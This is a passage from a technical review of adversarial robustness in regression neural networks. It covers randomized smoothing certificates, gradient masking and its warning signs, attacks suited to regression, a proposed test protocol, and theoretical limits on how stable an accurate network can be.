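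The two guarantees aren't fully comparable. α-smoothing limits how far the smoothed prediction can move from the original network's clean prediction, whereas Zhang and Frank's certificate measures movement from the smoothed prediction itself. Zhang and Frank's 90% is the confidence in their estimates, while α-smoothing's 90% is the probability that the output stays within the tolerance.

A radius of 0.21 limits the total L2 length of a change across all 784 pixels. It covers every attack that alters each pixel by up to 0.0075, or about two of the 255 brightness steps. The guarantee is useful against invisible changes, but not against visible ones. Zhang and Frank cite work suggesting that smoothing may be unable to give useful L-infinity certificates for natural images.

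To see how conservative the certificates were, they used PGD to search for the smallest damaging change to each image, with σ = 0.5. For 18 of the 100 images, PGD found no change of length up to 5 that broke the tolerance. For the other 82, the damaging changes it found were on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius. This gap may be partly due to slack in the certificates and partly due to PGD missing smaller damaging changes.

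On two images, however, PGD pushed the output change past the tolerance with perturbations smaller than the certified radius, which was too large by factors of 2.6 and 1.5. Zhang and Frank attribute this to estimation error and note that two failures in 100 are consistent with 95% confidence. Another possible cause is that their attack test averaged angles around the circle, while the certificate treats angles as ordinary numbers, so the two can disagree near 180 degrees.

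They also certified a ready-made network that estimates people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of six years. The average radius was 2.15 with the gradient version and 0.82 with α-smoothing, which certified no radius for 59 of the 100 faces. The network's typical error on clean images was 6.7 years, so a certified prediction could be off by more than a decade. All the methods had their largest radius at the highest noise level, where the smoothed predictions were less accurate. A certified radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the smoothed network's error.

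### Can a stability penalty enlarge the certificate?

The variance certificate has a direct link to the sampled stability penalty. What follows is a derivation, not a result that anyone has tested in these experiments. Write P for the plain sampled penalty at an input x, using the same Gaussian noise as the smoothing:

P = E[(f(x + e) − f(x))²]

The variance C measures the spread of the noisy predictions around their own mean, g(x), whereas P measures it around the clean prediction. The mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance, so C can't exceed P. More precisely,

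C = P − (g(x) − f(x))²

The radius is therefore still safe if P replaces C in its formula. With σ = 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.2, training that lowers the penalty at x from 0.01 to 0.0025 raises the guaranteed radius from 0.32 to 0.42.

Reducing the penalty increases the radius by a smaller factor when the network is already stable. Cutting the penalty to a quarter nearly doubles the radius if the penalty is large compared with τ². When it is small, the logarithm limits the gain, so another cut to a quarter, from 0.0025 to 0.000625, raises the radius only from 0.42 to 0.51.

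Jittering has an even neater connection. With Gaussian noise, its expected loss is

E[(f(x + e) − y)²] = C + (g(x) − y)²

which is the variance plus the squared error of the smoothed prediction. Jittering therefore trains for exactly the two things that a smoothed network needs, a stable base and an accurate average.

The Gaussian formula doesn't apply directly to ANSR, which samples uniformly from a ball. Even with Gaussian noise, ANSR's threshold t would leave some variance unpenalised, so a penalty of zero would mean only that the variance is at most t². For two neighbouring districts whose house values differ by 2, this bound is 4, which is too loose to certify a tolerance of 0.2.

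A low training penalty does not provide a certificate for a new input. The variance there may be much larger, and the defender still has to estimate it from fresh noisy predictions. The derivation suggests, however, that training with a sampled penalty should make good certificates more common. A simple test would be to train the same network with and without the penalty, then compare certified radii and smoothed errors on a test set.

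### Smoothing in trajectory prediction

The closest evidence comes from driving. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) applied randomized smoothing to Trajectron++ and ADAPT, two networks that predict where another vehicle will go next. The attacker is the driver of that vehicle, who changes its recent path by up to a set distance while keeping the motion physically possible. The data came from left turns in a driving simulator (L-GAP) and real traffic at German roundabouts (rounD).

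They averaged 20 noisy predictions for each forecast, adding the noise either to the vehicle's recorded positions or to its control inputs, such as acceleration. The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths, first without smoothing and then with it. The Trajectron++ results use position noise and the ADAPT results use control noise, both at the lowest level tested, equivalent to 0.25 metres.

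| Network and data set | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Up to 0.5 m | Up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.26 → 1.56 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.12 → 0.34 | 4.99 → 1.41 | 5.56 → 1.61 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

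With the best settings for each network, smoothing reduced the error under attack in every case, but by very different amounts. It made almost no difference to Trajectron++ on L-GAP. On rounD, it cut the same network's error under attack by more than half but nearly tripled its error on ordinary traffic. With strong control noise, the error of Trajectron++ under attack on rounD rose above 10 metres, about twice its undefended error under the smaller attacks.

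Adding noise during training as well had opposite effects on the two networks. On rounD, with control noise and the smallest attack, it cut the error of Trajectron++ from 2.82 to 0.49 metres but raised ADAPT's from 0.54 to 0.67. So training the base network on noise doesn't always improve the smoothed predictor, although Schumann and colleagues measured errors, not the variance a certificate would use.

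The attacks probably didn't find the worst case either. An attack that always found it would do at least as much damage when it could move the path by 1 metre as when it could move it by 0.5 metres, but on L-GAP the smoothed ADAPT had a lower error at 1 metre.

Schumann and colleagues leave certificates for these networks to future work. Computing them would take far more than 20 noisy predictions per forecast. Zhang and Frank used 10,000 for each rotated digit, which took 5 to 10 seconds on a data-centre graphics card and would be too slow for use in a moving car.

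## How could a gradient attack make a network look safer than it is?

A gradient attack finds a damaging input only if the network's gradients point towards one. If they don't, the attack does little damage even though harmful inputs exist within the attack radius, so the network looks safer than it is. This failure, called gradient masking, is a concern with stability penalties because many of them shrink the gradient at the training inputs, and attackers rely on the same kind of gradient.

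Small gradients alone don't defeat FGSM or PGD. Both attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry, so dividing the whole gradient by a thousand would change nothing. They fail when the gradient is exactly zero, or when its sign is a poor guide to the function further out. For example, take

f(x) = −0.1x + max(0, 20(x − 0.05))

with an input of 0 and a radius of 0.1. The gradient at 0 is −0.1, so an attacker who wants to raise the prediction lowers x to −0.1 and gains 0.01. Raising x to 0.1 would have gained 0.99. PGD makes the same mistake as FGSM, however many steps it takes. A squared output-gradient penalty at 0 is only 0.01, so it does almost nothing about the steep part.

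Starting PGD from random points helps here. A quarter of the starting points lie above 0.05, where the gradient points towards the steep part, so at least one of ten random starts reaches it 94% of the time. With many features, random starts may not be enough, because they almost never activate a ReLU that requires hundreds of small changes to add up.

### Five warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Some of the seven used operations that have no useful derivative. Others added randomness, or ran so many computations in sequence that the gradients vanished or exploded.

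The paper lists five signs of masking. They refer to an attack's success rate, so the right-hand column adapts them to regression.

| Sign in a classifier | Equivalent in a regression network |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks | FGSM causes a larger error than PGD at the same radius |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | An attack without gradients causes a larger error than PGD |
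| Attacks with no size limit sometimes fail | Even a huge radius doesn't push the output to the ends of its range |
| Random sampling finds harmful inputs that gradient attacks miss | A random change does more damage than PGD |
| A larger radius doesn't raise the success rate | The attacked error stays level or falls as the radius grows, although it is still below its maximum |

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran the test with no size limit on networks that read ballots, using a radius large enough to replace every pixel. Accuracy should have fallen to zero, but one network kept 16% under a multi-step attack. In regression, the last sign in the table appeared in the driving study by Schumann and colleagues, where a smoothed network had a lower error under a 1-metre attack than under a 0.5-metre one.

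Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector was free of gradient masking, because white-box attacks did great damage and attacks transferred from other networks did almost none. That is reasonable evidence, but a poorly designed black-box attack would also do almost no damage.

Gomes (2022) considers the signs of gradient masking crude because they mostly give yes-or-no answers (*Measuring the False Sense of Security*). One proposed alternative is the cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to the same input, where 1 means the same direction. This needs no class labels, so it also works for regression. It does need a baseline from a robust network of the same architecture, because a function that bends sharply gives a low score with or without a defence. An undefended classifier scored 0.06, about the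 same as one with masked gradients.

### From a checklist to adaptive attacks

Researchers now expect testers to use adaptive attacks, which they design for the particular defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others, which also calls for several kinds of attack and a check that each has converged.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, automates part of this for classifiers. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack, a random search. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that masking doesn't affect Square Attack because it uses no gradients. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable did much worse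 under this stricter test.

AutoAttack doesn't work on a regression network without changes. Its versions of PGD maximise losses built from class scores, and its boundary search looks for a decision boundary, which a regression network doesn't have. The adaptive step size and the random search would be easy to reuse in an attack that raises or lowers the prediction itself.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* found that existing gradient attacks worked poorly on networks for tabular data, where some features are categories, some can't change, and some depend on each other. Nguyen and Raff's attacker could change every feature freely, which avoided these difficulties but made the attack less realistic.

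Roy and colleagues found that differential evolution outperformed PGD at attacking heat-exchanger regression networks whose architectures had unreliable gradients. Differential evolution keeps a set of candidate changes to the input, combines them to make new ones and retains those that cause larger errors. These networks were trained without a stability penalty, so gradients can be unreliable for an attacker even when there is no defence. Clean accuracy didn't reveal the vulnerability either. All four architectures had clean errors between 1.3% and 1.5%, but changing three inputs pushed the error above 30% in 13% to 94.5% of cases, depending on the architecture.

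### Do gradient penalties mask gradients?

The best evidence comes from classifiers, and it is fairly reassuring. Gomes trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and penalised the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under attacks with an L-infinity radius of 8/255. The black-box attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

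| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Black-box | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5 | 12.0 | 4.5 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 13.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial training, PGD at 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM at 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The last row shows clear masking. The network did better under FGSM than on clean images but failed completely under PGD. The penalised networks did not show this pattern. Their accuracy fell by a few points as the attacks got stronger, and the black-box attack was the weakest. The penalty gave real protection, though much less than PGD training did.

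*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reported a similar result with a loss-gradient penalty. Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the attack radius grew, and adding more attacks to AutoAttack raised the attack success rate by only 0.08%.

TRADES is a classification defence that penalises the worst change in the network's output. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes work by Li and others showing that, with some settings, gradient masking made TRADES look more robust than it was. Testers therefore need to check each trained network, not just the method.

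### Which way should the attacker push?

An attack that follows the gradient of the squared error can't start from an exact prediction, because the gradient there is zero. Otherwise, it pushes the prediction further from the true value, so a tiny initial error can determine whether the attack raises or lowers the prediction.

For a linear function, the direction of the attack makes little difference when the residual is small, because the prediction can move equally far both ways. The direction can matter a lot when the output has a limited range. Suppose a network's output lies between 0 and 1, the true value is 0.88 and the prediction is 0.90. The attack pushes the prediction up because it is already above the true value, so the squared error can't exceed 0.0144. Pushing it down could raise the error to 0.77. If the clean prediction had been 0.86, the same attack would have pushed down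 and might have found this larger error.

The remedy is to run the attack twice, once to raise the prediction and once to lower it, and keep the result with the larger error. Neither run uses the residual, so the attack still works when the original prediction is exact. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025) shows that the choice of gradient sign set the direction of the error in a model of signal loss in 5G networks.

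Real attackers often care about which way the estimate moves, too. *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index* considers an insurer that estimates clients' body mass index from photographs. A client would presumably want a lower estimate, even if the network's estimate is already slightly too high.

### Outputs with a limited range

A sigmoid output layer can make the gradient vanish. Write z for the value that enters the sigmoid and s for the output. The output gradient is then

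∇s = s(1 − s) ∇z

When z is 10, the factor s(1 − s) is about 0.00005. This doesn't affect FGSM and PGD, because the gradient's signs are still correct. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, s rounds to exactly 1 once z passes about 17. The computed gradient is then zero, so both attacks leave the input unchanged.

Clipping predictions to a known range has a similar effect, because the gradient is zero wherever the clip applies. The clip limits the damage, but an attack that differentiates the clipped output may miss damage that is still possible. Athalye and colleagues handle such operations by running the real network forwards and using a differentiable substitute to compute gradients. For a sigmoid or a clip, the attacker can instead raise or lower z, since a higher z never gives a lower output.

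A loss-gradient penalty may even encourage saturation. With a sigmoid output, the loss gradient is 2(s − y)s(1 − s)∇z. Training can shrink it by fitting the data, by making z less sensitive to the input, or by pushing z to an extreme. Pushing z to an extreme adds little error where the true value is near 0 or 1. It gives some real protection, because an attacker has to move z a long way to change the output much. But it also reduces the pressure on training to shrink ∇z, which determines how far the attacker can move z.

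### The Malware anomaly

In Nguyen and Raff's study, PGD produced at least as large a mean error as FGSM in 29 of the 30 combinations of task and training method. The exception was the loss-gradient penalty on Malware, the one task with a sigmoid output. In that case, the squared error was 0.169 under FGSM and 0.157 under PGD.

Every FGSM change was within the radius allowed to PGD, so the true worst-case error was at least the 0.169 found by FGSM, and the PGD figure is too low. For ANSR, pseudo-Huber and the undefended network on the same task, the error under PGD was 13% to 16% higher than under FGSM. A similar increase here would give about 0.19 or 0.20, still below ANSR's 0.251. The penalty would therefore probably still have a lower error than ANSR, unless both attacks missed changes that cause much larger errors.

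The anomaly suggests masking but doesn't prove it. The gap of 0.012 is small compared with the standard deviations between training runs, 0.044 and 0.034. But both attacks presumably targeted the same six networks, so the useful comparison is the difference between the attacks within each network. The paper doesn't report those differences or how often the sigmoid saturated.

PGD can also produce a weaker attack than FGSM even without saturation. Suppose that as one feature increases, the error rises slightly until the change reaches 0.03, falls until 0.06, and then rises sharply up to 0.1. PGD with steps of 0.025 moves back and forth between 0.025 and 0.05, while FGSM jumps to 0.1. Nguyen and Raff's PGD was prone to this because it always started from the unaltered input and used the last point it reached rather than the most damaging one it had passed through.

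Nguyen and Raff chose the penalty weight that gave the lowest error under PGD. That error can be low either because the network is stable or because its gradients are misleading, so this choice adds to the doubt. Their attack also followed the sign of the residual, so the errors measured under attack may be too low for all the Malware networks, including the undefended one.

FGSM and PGD nearly agree on the other tasks, which is consistent with the networks being almost linear. But both attacks could still be making the same mistake, because they start from the same point and follow the same first gradient. The paper gives no results for the other four signs.

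The Boston Housing network has 13 hidden ReLUs, which have at most 8,192 on/off combinations. Within each combination the prediction is linear, so linear programming can find its highest and lowest values inside the attack radius. Checking every combination gives the exact worst case without an attack.

### Attacks designed for regression

*An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* already includes the two-way test. It works as follows:

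1. Compute the Jacobian at the input.
2. Find the change that would move the output furthest if the network were linear.
3. Apply both this change and its opposite to the real network, and keep the one with the larger error.

In the one-feature example at the start of this section, this would find the damage that PGD missed, because the opposite change moves the input onto the steep part.

The table shows the paper's results for an L2 radius of 0.1. The errors and deviations are mean absolute values, and the power-plant and flight-time rows are in thousandths.

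| Data set | Clean error | Error, random noise | Error, attack | Deviation, random noise | Deviation, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 6.4 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Red wine | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Abalone | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flight time | 9.2 | 9.6 | 20.9 | 2.6 | 11.8 |

The mean absolute error cannot rise by more than the mean deviation. Under attack it rose by almost exactly that much on every data set, so the attack nearly always pushed predictions away from the true values. Refining the changes with projected gradient steps made the attack only slightly stronger, which again suggests that the networks were nearly linear within the radius.

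For networks with several outputs and an L-infinity limit, Balda and colleagues use a greedy approximation. It goes through the input features from most to least influential, changing each in the direction that adds to the outputs' movement so far. If two outputs have gradients of (3, −2, 1) and (1, 0, 2), it raises the first feature, then raises the third and lowers the second. At a radius of 0.1, this moves the outputs by 0.6 and 0.3, the most possible for a linear network. The method needs the whole Jacobian, which has 8.6 billion entries for a network that adds two colour channels to a 256 by 256 grey photograph. For large networks, Balda and colleagues instead use the loss gradient from a random starting point.

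Later studies have not always used such careful tests. Yu and colleagues tested their training loss on tabular data with FGSM at a radius of 0.1 and five-step PGD at a radius of 0.3. PGD did more damage, but its larger radius could explain that, so the comparison can't reveal masking. On two image data sets, the FGSM radius was 1/255. If the PGD radius of 0.3 used the same pixel scale, it was 76 times as large, yet PGD raised one rival method's error on rotated digits only from 6.8 to 7.1 degrees. Such a small increase would be a strong warning sign of masking, although a difference in units could also explain it.

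The paper's networks also add random noise to an internal layer. An attack on a randomised network should average the gradient over many noise draws, but the paper doesn't mention averaging when it describes its attacks. The new loss had the lowest attacked error in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the problems with the attacks make it hard to know how robust any of the networks were.

### Error, deviation and rank

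Attacked error mixes accuracy with stability, and output deviation ignores accuracy, so neither is enough without the clean error.

In the Jacobian attack paper, a defence that limits each layer's spectral norm cut the deviation under attack from 0.12 to 0.017 on red wine and from 0.72 to 0.23 on abalone. But the comparison doesn't include the defended networks' errors on clean inputs, so the wine network may have become stable by predicting nearly the same quality for every wine.

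The same paper uses a percentage error that averages only over inputs whose error rose. Because it leaves out inputs whose error fell, this measure makes harmless noise look harmful. On the red wine data, random noise scores 0.33 and the attack scores 0.41, although the noise left the mean error unchanged.

One set of predictions can have a higher rank correlation than another but also a larger root mean squared error. Suppose three pictures deserve scores of 40, 50 and 60. Predictions of 60, 70 and 80 have a perfect rank correlation and an error of 20. Predictions of 51, 50 and 49 have an error of 9 but put the pictures in reverse order. A search engine that sorts pictures needs the right order, while a website that rejects pictures below a fixed score needs accurate values.

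Another option is to report the smallest input change that moves the prediction by a stated tolerance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates classifiers with sets of attacks that search for the smallest successful change. In regression, this measure avoids relying on a single attack radius but requires a sensible tolerance.

### A test protocol

The following protocol covers the faults described above. The numbers are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

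1. Choose the norm, the radius and the tolerated output change before training. Tune the defence with one set of attacks on validation data, and test it with a stronger set on separate data.
2. Measure the clean error and compare it with that of a constant prediction.
3. Run PGD to raise the output and again to lower it, using the value before any sigmoid or clip. Use the unaltered input and ten random starting points, with 100 steps from each. If the network is random, average the gradient over many draws.
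4. Repeat with a smaller step size. If the damage still increases, the attack hasn't converged, so run it for longer.
5. Run a random search or differential evolution within the same radius. Also attack an undefended network trained on the same data, and apply the resulting changes to the defended network.
6. For each input, keep the most damaging point that any attack visited, including the FGSM point. Record the largest error and the largest deviation separately, because different changes may cause them.
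7. Repeat at half, twice and four times the radius, and then at a very large one. The worst error should never fall as the radius grows. If the output has a known range, check whether the largest attacks reach its ends.
8. Report the clean error, attacked error and output deviation at every radius, with the 95th percentile as well as the average. Add rank correlation if the application depends on order.
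9. Retrain with several random seeds, and report the difference between attacks within each network.

If the random search or the transferred changes often do more damage than PGD, the tester should improve the gradient attack before judging the defence. Step 3 takes 2,200 gradient computations per input at each radius, which is trivial for networks as small as Nguyen and Raff's. For a large image network, a tester could run the full protocol on a few hundred randomly chosen inputs.

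## How stable can an accurate regression network be?

A network that predicts the same value for every input is perfectly stable but useless. Every stability penalty that applies to all changes in output, however small, pulls a network towards such a constant function. Long before it gets there, the network may over-smooth, meaning that it responds less to its inputs than the true function does and so misses real differences between them.

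Suppose the true value equals the input x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a network predicts cx. An attacker can change the network's input by up to 0.1 without changing the true value.

| Slope c | Output deviation | Clean squared error | Attacked squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.292 |
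| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Flattening this network reduces its output deviation but makes its predictions worse, with or without an attack. The network with slope 1 is exactly right on clean inputs, but an attack causes an error of 0.1. No predictor can guarantee a smaller error at every input.

### When the true function moves

The network receives only the altered input, but it has to predict the true value of the original, which could be anywhere within the attack radius. If the true function takes different values at the possible originals, no single prediction can match them all. The prediction halfway between the lowest and highest of those values has the smallest worst-case error, which is half the gap between them. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, prove that the worst error of any predictor is at least half the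 largest such gap, even if its designer knows the true function.

The floor is the lowest worst-case error that any network can achieve under attack, and it applies only where the attack leaves the true value unchanged. If the true function is 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ and the L-infinity radius is 0.1, the floor is 0.6. For a true function with Lipschitz constant K and an attack of radius ε, the floor is at most Kε. If the true function jumps from 0 to 1, the floor is 0.5 however small the radius.

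In practice nobody knows the true function, so there is also the ordinary error of estimating it from noisy data. Statisticians describe the best possible result by the minimax error, the smallest error that a method can guarantee for every function in a class. Peng and Yang show that the minimax error under attack is, in order of magnitude, the ordinary minimax error plus the largest floor in the class. In later work, Peng and Yang prove that for smooth functions this also holds for errors averaged over inputs. For Lipschitz functions of d features and n training examples, the average error is of the order

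n^(−1/(d + 2)) + ε

The two terms are equal at a critical attack radius. Below this radius the attack makes little difference to the error, and above it the attack dominates. More data shrinks only the first term, so it also lowers the critical radius. With one feature, the critical radius is about 0.1 for a thousand examples and 0.01 for a million, so an attack of radius 0.05 hardly matters with a thousand examples but causes most of the error with a million. Smoother functions are easier to estimate, so their critical radius is smaller.

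With 13 features, as in Boston Housing, bringing the critical radius down to 0.1 would take about 10¹⁵ examples. Yet in Nguyen and Raff's experiment, an attack of that size on house prices more than tripled the undefended network's squared error. The formula doesn't rule this out, because it ignores constants and describes the best method on the hardest Lipschitz function. A network trained in the usual way may be much more fragile.

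### Smoothing after training

Peng and Yang also give a method that attains the minimax rate, which they call the plug-in estimator:

1. Estimate the true function from the training data in the ordinary way.
2. For a new input, find the highest and lowest values of this estimate within the attack radius.
3. Predict the midpoint of the two.

This method's worst error is at most the estimate's ordinary worst error plus the floor. Except near the edges of the input space, the method changes the prediction only where the estimate bends, because the value at the centre of a straight segment is already halfway between the values at its ends. For f(x) = |x| and a radius of 0.1, it predicts 0.05 at x = 0, halfway between the lowest and highest possible true values, 0 and 0.1.

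In a simulation with two features and 200 training examples, the true function was the distance from the centre of a square. Ordinary local linear regression had a worst error of 0.0273 under attack. Adding a ridge penalty reduced it only to 0.0271, while the plug-in step reduced it to 0.0221. (The paper gives the attack radius for these figures as 0.5, which must be a misprint. An attack that large could reach the whole square from its centre, and the lowest achievable worst error would be about 0.35.) The ridge penalty did so little because it flattened each local fit without limiting how much the fits at neighbouring points differed. Similarly, a gradient penalty that acts only at training points does not limit the gradient between them.

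A defender could apply the plug-in step to a neural network by running PGD upwards and downwards from every new input. This would require knowing the attack radius and make each prediction much slower, and the guarantee would fail if PGD missed the extremes. In a later paper, Peng and Yang construct a different estimator, based on local polynomials, that works without knowing the radius or the smoothness of the true function and loses at most a logarithmic factor. When the radius is known and above the critical value, the same kind of estimator should fit each polynomial over a window about as wide as the radius. Below that value, the usual window suffices.

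An estimator also has to be accurate everywhere, not just on average. If it is badly wrong at a few isolated points, its average error can still be very low, but an attacker can move nearby inputs onto those points.

### What fitting the noise costs

Training data usually contain noise, and a network that fits the noise has to bend more sharply than the true function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on how sharply. Let the network have p parameters and let σ² be the variance of the noise in the targets. If its mean squared error on n training examples is at most σ² − γ, then with high probability its L2 Lipschitz constant is at least of the order

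(γ/σ) √(nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of parameters therefore halves the bound. Keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with the data takes about nd parameters, d times as many as it normally takes just to fit n points.

The theorem assumes that the targets lie between −1 and 1 and contain some noise, that the parameters aren't enormous, and that the network's output changes smoothly with them. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property, including Gaussians scaled so that a typical input has length 1, and mixtures of a few such distributions.

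The proof is easiest to follow for targets that are randomly +1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant K can't be near both values on large parts of the input space. For at least one of the values, the chance that the function is near it at a random input is at most about exp(−d/K²). The chance of matching all n targets is then about exp(−nd/K²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/K², which rearranges to give the bound.

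The bound is nearly the best possible. A function with one smooth bump around each training point can fit any targets using about nd parameters, and its Lipschitz constant doesn't grow with n.

For CT Slices, nd is about 20 million, while Nguyen and Raff's network has roughly 148,000 parameters, so the factor √(nd/p) is about 12, ignoring constants. But the law applies only if the network's training error is below the noise level, and the paper doesn't report whether it is.

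That condition matters for stability penalties because they usually raise the training error. If a penalised network's training error stays at or above the noise level, the law doesn't limit how smooth the network can be. The true regression function has a training error of about σ², however smooth it is. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large network, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped. A penalty may have the same effect.

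A small gradient penalty doesn't contradict the law either. The law concerns only the steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with an extremely small average squared gradient. Such a function is flat over nearly all of the input space and steep only in the rest. Under the law, a large network is necessary for smoothness but doesn't guarantee it.

### Relaxing the assumptions

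*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) removes the condition on the inputs. For any norm and any data in a bounded region, it obtains a bound of order √(n/p), weaker by a factor of √d. This affects how large a robust network has to be. Bubeck and Sellke speculated that robust ImageNet classifiers might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues think that about as many parameters as training examples may be enough, and point to ImageNet models with 10 to 100 million parameters.

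Their second bound holds for a model of any size. Fitting below the noise level requires a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), because n points in d dimensions are about n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbours, while the noise in their targets stays the same. Going from a thousand examples to a million raises this factor from 10 to 100 in three dimensions, but only from 1.7 to 2.9 in 13 dimensions. Wu and colleagues suggest that using fewer training examples may sometimes help. For regression, it makes more sense to keep the data and stop fitting the noise, since more data improves the estimate of the true function.

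*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the kind Nguyen and Raff used. For Gaussian inputs or inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a network with m hidden units must have a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, however large its weights are. Each ReLU creates a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel each other, so a small Lipschitz constant limits how sharp every crease can be. With three layers, the law holds only if the weights are restricted, because Bubeck and Sellke found networks with huge weights that break it.

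*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024) extends the law to Bregman divergence losses, a family that includes squared error. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg, Fono and colleagues prove a version for classifiers with discontinuous outputs.

None of these bounds gives the attacked error on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the bounds to that error with a short argument. For a network with Lipschitz constant K, an attack of L2 radius ε can raise the root mean squared training error by at most Kε. On new data, the expected squared error can't be below σ², even without an attack. Suppose σ² is 0.25, the mean squared training error is 0.16, K is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. The attacked training error is then at most (0.4 + 0.05)², or about 0.20, while the expected attacked error on new data is at least 0.25. A smooth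 network that has fitted noise will therefore look more robust on its training data than it is.

### The price in clean accuracy

Even a network that doesn't fit the noise may have to give up some clean accuracy. Krainovic and colleagues give an exact formula for the linear denoiser that jittering can learn. As before, S² is the mean squared length of the signal, N² is that of the noise inside the signal's subspace, and ε is the L2 attack radius. The clean squared error of the most robust linear denoiser is

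S²N² / (S² + N² − ε²)

for attacks smaller than the signal. The error grows with ε because the denoiser has to shrink its output further. For S = 1 and N = 0.5, the formula gives the following results. The last two columns compare the robust denoiser with the ordinary one, which multiplies by 0.80 at every radius.

| Radius | Robust multiplier | Robust denoiser, clean error | Robust denoiser, attacked error | Ordinary denoiser, attacked error |
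|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.56 |

At a radius of 0.5, making the denoiser robust raises its error on clean measurements by 25% and lowers its error on attacked measurements by 11%. The robust denoiser has the lower overall error only if more than about 39% of the measurements are attacked.

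At an attack radius of 1, where the attack can cancel the signal, always predicting zero is the right choice. Krainovic and colleagues found that their U-nets also output zero when trained for very large attacks. So whether a network is over-smoothed depends partly on the attack its designer expects.

The trade-off also depends on noise. If N is zero, the formula gives a clean error of zero at every radius below S, so the most robust linear denoiser is also the most accurate. The example at the start of this section had no noise either, and flattening the network only made it worse.

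The formula compares linear denoisers that are already the best of their kind. An ordinary trained network may be far from optimal, so a penalty can sometimes reduce both errors. ANSR did so on the crime data, where the undefended network had fitted the clean data badly.

### Systems that should be sensitive

Some functions that a network has to learn change sharply with small changes in input. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, two almost identical states soon become very different. A network that forecasts such a system must reproduce this sensitivity, but a stability penalty is meant to remove it.

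Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, study networks that predict how fast a physical system is changing. A solver uses each prediction to move the system forward a short step, then asks for another. If the predicted rate of change is wrong by at most e and the network has Lipschitz constant K, the error in the forecast after time t is at most

(e/K)(exp(Kt) − 1)

With e = 0.01 and t = 5, this limit is 0.22 for K = 0.5, 1.5 for K = 1 and 110 for K = 2. A smaller Lipschitz constant K therefore lowers the limit sharply when e is fixed, but flattening the network increases e if the real system is steep.

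Flattening also distorts how forecasts spread. If the true distance between nearby states grows as exp(t), two states that start 0.001 apart will be about 0.15 apart after five units of time. A network with half that growth rate would put them only 0.012 apart, so its forecasts would look about twelve times more certain than they should. Janvier and Meunier argue that penalties which force nearby states together suit systems that settle into a steady state, not chaotic ones. They raise the same objection to training on noisy inputs.

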